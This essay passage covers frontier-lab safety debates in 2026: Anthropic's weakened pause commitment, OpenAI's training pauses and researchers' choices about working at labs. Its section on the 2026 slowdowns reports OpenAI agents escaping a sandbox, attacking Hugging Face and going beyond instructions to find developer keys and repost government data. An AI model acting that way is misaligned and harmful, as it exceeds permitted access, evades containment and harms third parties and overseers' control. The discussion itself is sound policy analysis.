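Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company's reason, now part of its policy, is Alexander's race premise.

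Anthropic still has two promises to delay, and both depend on what its competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or greatly speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
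- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The first promise would matter most to someone who shares Alexander's hope, but it is unlikely to apply when several labs are closely matched. The second requires detailed knowledge of rivals' safety work, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its managers. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve a Risk Report if a decision to go ahead rests heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway.

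The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. An executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Karnofsky had argued in 2025 that people misunderstood such policies. METR's original proposal let a company continue if its competitors were going ahead with equally weak protections, provided it was open about doing so. But the opening sentence of Anthropic's 2025 policy carried no such qualification, whatever exceptions came later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

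People worried about AI had a say in the decision, and at least some of them thought the old promise was unwise. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a large part of his job had been working out what the next version of the policy should look like. He said that he would stop development himself if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would first ask whether stopping would lead to regulation and persuade other labs to follow, or whether they would laugh and carry on. Those who think unilateral pauses are futile can see this as influence working well, while those who share Zarkesh's fear that a duty to stay ahead distorts judgement will suspect that competition had changed the insiders' minds.

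### Who caused the slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI has slowed down more visibly. In July 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during tests. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered only some of the company's training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

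The new security measures did not prevent agents from escaping again in September, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Some had found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others had reposted Securities and Exchange Commission information elsewhere online. Neither case appeared to expose anything secret. Within hours OpenAI paused training of its latest models and promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It also delayed releasing a model, apparently GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Talk 1200's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's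 Culture Is Broken* (2026).

Both training pauses followed accidents that OpenAI had just disclosed, while lawmakers and experts were pressing the labs to slow down. Safety staff may have affected how the company responded, since a lab without them might have fixed the flaw and continued training. But they were not obviously gaining power. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. By mid-August, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Since OpenAI was slowing down while it lost many of the people whose job was to urge caution, the accidents are the likelier cause of the pauses.

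Insiders played a larger part in the July employee letter. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask any lab to slow down immediately. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July, including Dario Amodei's, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark also signed. The attack on Hugging Face made the subject urgent, but an accident alone could not have led so many senior people from competing companies to sign the same letter. Years of friendly contact between safety advocates and lab staff probably helped.

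The signatories wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This counts against Karnofsky's view of the race, although people who sign such a letter are not a random sample of lab staff. Their influence is also limited because they were asking for something only governments could fully provide, and in September Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". By then the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, Condon reported, and Altman had appeared before the UN Security Council. Such calls require little of the companies, but they make it harder for opponents of regulation to claim that the whole industry is against it.

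The sacrifices that Zarkesh praised at Anthropic were larger. The postponed training run is the best candidate for a slowdown that insiders brought about, because the company gave up something valuable and no law required it to. But it did so in a year of alarming accidents and public resignations, including Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic, and these events may have persuaded its leaders more than any internal argument.

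David Robinson's exit from OpenAI is evidence against the idea that cooperation has given safety advocates influence over the labs. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted the kind of rigour expected of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

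Robinson's main objection was to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI had stopped training its latest models a week earlier, but it did so after its agents had escaped for a second time, and Robinson wanted a company careful enough to stop before the first escape.

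## Should a worried researcher work at a frontier lab?

Whether a lab like Anthropic does more good than harm doesn't settle whether a worried researcher should work there, though people who fear AI often assume it does. One more hire may add little to a good lab, and a researcher at a harmful lab may still do useful work, for example by catching a flaw that nobody else there would have looked for.

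### What one person changes

The effect of taking a job depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a researcher turns down a post and somebody equally good takes it, the lab's output hardly changes. People use this argument, called replaceability, to excuse capabilities research, but it reduces the credit for safety research in the same way.

The next-best candidate would also give up another job to join the lab. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would do 10 units of useful safety work a year at a lab or 5 at an independent group, and that the next-best candidate would do 8 at the lab or 4 outside. If the researcher joins the lab, together they do 14 units. If the candidate joins instead, they do 13, so the researcher should take the job. But if the candidate would leave the field after being rejected, the total is only 10 when the researcher joins and still 13 when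 the candidate does, so the researcher should stay outside.

Labs don't always have a fixed number of posts. If a lab hires every strong applicant, each one who accepts is a researcher it would otherwise lack, so "somebody else would do it" is no excuse for joining. The excuse is also weaker for a group, because a lab that can easily replace one specialist may be unable to replace fifty.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against joining a frontier lab. It says one extra researcher is unlikely to improve the odds substantially, even one who resists the lab's incentives. That may be true, but one extra researcher may not change much outside the labs either.

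### Joe Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the fullest defence of taking such a job. Joe Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote reports on how AI might seek power or deceive its makers. Anthropic hired him to help write the description of how its model Claude should think and behave. He grants that this work may miss the main danger, because an AI that ignores its instructions could be deadly however good the instructions are. He thought his background suited the job, and he wanted to see at first hand the pressures he had been writing about.

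He tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm. Like Karnofsky, he thinks a frontier lab can set an example for the industry and publish evidence of danger, and he adds that it can argue for regulation with unusual credibility. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, and he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. In a footnote, however, he says he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing such things at a crippling cost to its business. That is a big exception, because the benefits most people hope for as AI nears superintelligence are expensive.

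Later critics give Anthropic some of the same credit. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but expects its lead to be less than a month when the time comes to use it for alignment work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. A worried researcher choosing between labs may only need to know which is best, but one deciding whether to join any lab also needs to know whether the best one is good enough.

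Carlsmith doesn't think his decision to work at Anthropic depends on the company being good for the world. He says that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. But a particular job can be an exception. He knows safety researchers at institutions he trusts less than Anthropic, and thinks they are right to be there. This seems correct, but it only supports taking certain jobs.

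### Working for restraint from outside

Some of Carlsmith's critics think that capability restraint matters most and that people can best promote it from outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist it. He answers that the world also needs to learn how to make AI safe, because most proposals for restraint are meant to give people time to do that. He adds that a lab can itself promote restraint by measuring danger well and sharing the evidence.

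The first answer is convincing unless one hopes for a halt lasting many decades. The second depends on what the company chooses to share. A researcher who finds something alarming at a lab usually can't publish it without permission and, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, may not be free to take an important alignment insight elsewhere.

Carlsmith also accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety. Those employees may become too alike in their thinking or reluctant to criticise the company, and if Anthropic goes wrong, so will much of the field. In one online discussion, a participant who had kept spreadsheets guessed that Anthropic employed about 55% of the ability-weighted safety talent in effective altruism. Another participant doubted this, and the weighting is subjective, but even half that share would be a lot for one company.

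He has no real answer to this objection and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet". He thinks he can do his job much better at Anthropic, which is plausible for someone writing Claude's specification. It is less plausible for a researcher whose work a university, a government institute or a non-profit could also support. Each new hire also makes the concentration a little worse.

### Speech and judgement inside a company

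Before accepting the job, Carlsmith negotiated what he could write. Anthropic has to approve anything about his own work there. He can publish on other subjects, including AI risk, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed. He says that if he couldn't write roughly as he wants, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

Those are generous terms, but he was a well-known writer when he asked for them. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes the position of a former junior employee. Ivan Vendrov published recollections from 2022 and 2023. He chose emotional moments partly because sharing them would not go against the spirit of his confidentiality agreements, and he hoped former colleagues would fill in the rest.

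Colleagues can also change what a person believes. Carlsmith planned to stay in contact with people who disagree with Anthropic, but he would not promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn something. He had already published his main views, which makes it easier for others to see if he changes his mind. However, readers can't tell from that record whether evidence or his colleagues' influence caused the change.

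Zarkesh recognised the extent of his motivated reasoning only after he left Anthropic. He says people who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. His experience supports the objection, but after leaving he spent three months talking mostly to people outside the company, who may also have influenced him.

### The dispute over equity

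Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. A reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking them when his judgement of Claude might imply that the company should stop training or selling a model. The reader argued that somebody with that responsibility should not stand to lose a fortune by saying the company should stop.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest is real and that refusing the shares would largely remove it. But he was unwilling to turn down so much money casually. He could donate much of it, and he also wanted financial security and money to fund his own projects and help his family. He decided to accept the shares for now, though he might give them up later.

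Another Anthropic employee replied that the value of their shares had almost no effect on their judgement, and that they could not remember ever thinking about it when arguing for something that would cost the company money. They worried more about being influenced by their friends' opinions, their status and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. They had also legally pledged half their equity to charity. A critic answered that people are often unaware of what influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical.

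The critics have the stronger argument here. Pledging shares to charity removes much of the selfish motive for wanting a high share price, but a donor who hopes to fund safety work can still fund more of it if Anthropic does well. When Vendrov was hired, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. A company full of generous shareholders might find it even harder to stop, since stopping would also take money from good causes. As of September 2026, Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could value it at close to $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

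One participant reasonably argued that holding shares may help an employee persuade colleagues to accept an expensive precaution, because the employee can say that it will cost everyone in the room, including themselves. Carlsmith also mentioned paying safety staff the same total amount in cash. This would remove most of the conflict without paying them less than capabilities staff, but the company would have to offer it.

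### What joining endorses

The last objection is that when a respected safety researcher joins a lab, outsiders trust the lab more than they should. Carlsmith wrote his post partly to prevent this. He says he trusts Anthropic more than some of its competitors, but worries more about misaligned AI than its typical employee does and might push harder for regulation.

He concedes much more than most critics would expect from a new employee. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic causes or contributes to such a disaster. He knows of no lab with an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't justify the present risk, and that the only acceptable reason to try is that somebody else would build it anyway. He also thinks Anthropic may one day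 have to quit the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

Anyone who reads the post will not mistake his move for full approval. But few new employees publish anything similar, and a company can cite how many safety researchers it employs without mentioning their reservations. Readers also asked him what circumstances would make it right for Anthropic to quit, since the post doesn't specify any. Without such criteria, an employee who expects to recognise the moment has to do so while subject to the influences the post lists.

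### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

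He had been at Anthropic for only four months when he resigned, and he gave up shares that would have vested two months later, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still had equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected pressure to make companies cut corners. His resignation is therefore better evidence about the mood among researchers than about any particular failure at Anthropic.

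Coxon asked whether other researchers should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, which they could do without quitting. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

### What Hubinger and Marks could say

Two Anthropic team leaders confirmed much of his account without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (quoted in Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*). Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity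 that the most senior employees were the most concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reported.

Anthropic's staff can therefore tell the public that their company may help kill everyone and does not know how to prevent it. Hubinger had already published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues. He thanked Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, and others for discussing it or commenting on it.

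But neither man publicly endorsed Coxon's charge that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and Hubinger's remark that it was trying its best suggests that he disagreed. Their statements were also close to what their chief executive, Dario Amodei, was willing to say. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). But when Anderson Cooper asked him on television whether AI could kill all humans, he changed the subject, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), by Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of the labs. An employee publicly opposing a particular launch or Anthropic's lobbying on a bill would be a harder test of free speech.

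The episode also shows that people who leave and people who stay can help each other. Coxon's post had 169 million views within five days, and paddo attributes its reach to the insiders who confirmed it. Jan Leike's similar warning when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn about 6 million. Other things had happened by 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, but Coxon would have been easier to dismiss if everyone who agreed with him had already left.

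### Joe Benton's move to METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, the independent evaluator, about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he describes former colleagues who want to do right but feel trapped between handing the race to less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm.

Benton thinks engineers can build the technical means to control the pace of AI. He would count merely holding progress at its present speed as a success. Companies would need legal protection to slow down together, because competition law might treat their agreement as collusion. Above all, they would need political pressure, which he doubts will come while outsiders cannot see what frontier labs are doing. A lab could lose control of its systems, or its AI could begin rapidly improving itself, without the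 public ever knowing. He therefore wants companies to report accidents and near misses, disclose how fast their models are improving, and let independent assessors check their safety work against minimum standards.

This challenges Carlsmith's claim that a lab can promote restraint by sharing evidence. A company's own evidence may be honest, but outsiders can't easily verify it, and Benton can do more about that from METR. He also knows from experience what an evaluator should look for. But METR still needs access to the labs, so his new job partly depends on people inside them who are willing to grant it.

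### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter in the newsletter *Transformer* titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". He argued that company safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He did not condemn people who stay, and granted that they have far more information and resources than the public. He also admitted that he had once dismissed warnings because he loved his work.

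Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that will not scheme and will obey human safety instructions. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he told his readers that it lacked "time, and people like you". His interest in hiring them does not make him wrong, and LawZero gives them a concrete alternative, but they should assess its prospects as carefully as they would a lab's.

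His argument is more persuasive for a large group than for one person. If many safety researchers left together, the labs could not easily replace them, and the public would notice. A single researcher who left quietly might just be replaced by someone less worried. But a mass departure could also remove the people inside the labs who are most likely to object, which is why Alexander opposes campaigns to make them quit. Bengio's observation that safety teams have failed to stop the race doesn't settle whether things would be better without them.

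### Safety work and pretraining

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours first published advice on working at frontier AI companies in 2023 and revised it in May 2024, after events had made it more concerned. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) gave their overall view as "it's complicated", because the answer depends on the role and the company. They warned that the vast majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up AI progress, even outside research and engineering, but made an exception for some roles, such as alignment research. Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause and the accidents of 2026 came after this revision, and both strengthen the case for caution.

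Benton had the kind of job that is easiest to justify under the inside strategy. If Anthropic is going to build stronger models whatever he does, research that makes them safer is useful even if the world would be better without Anthropic. It is harder to compare that work with what he could do elsewhere, and a reasonable person could have decided either way. Safety research can also speed up the race by making models more useful. Carlsmith thinks parts of the safety community have worried about this too much, though he sees arguments on both sides.

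Pretraining work is much harder to defend. It directly makes models more powerful, so a worried researcher has to rely mainly on Karnofsky's defence of racing, and anything that weakens that defence weakens the case for the job. Being replaceable strengthens that case only a little. If somebody else would do the work equally well, the researcher does less harm by staying but also does less to keep the careful lab ahead. An exceptionally good pretraining researcher is harder to replace and so speeds up AI more.

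Such a researcher might still stay for the chance to influence colleagues or to warn the public later, as Coxon did. But safety staff have these benefits too, without working on capabilities. Anthropic has recently moved many capabilities researchers to safety work, so a worried member of its pretraining team could ask for a transfer before deciding whether to resign.
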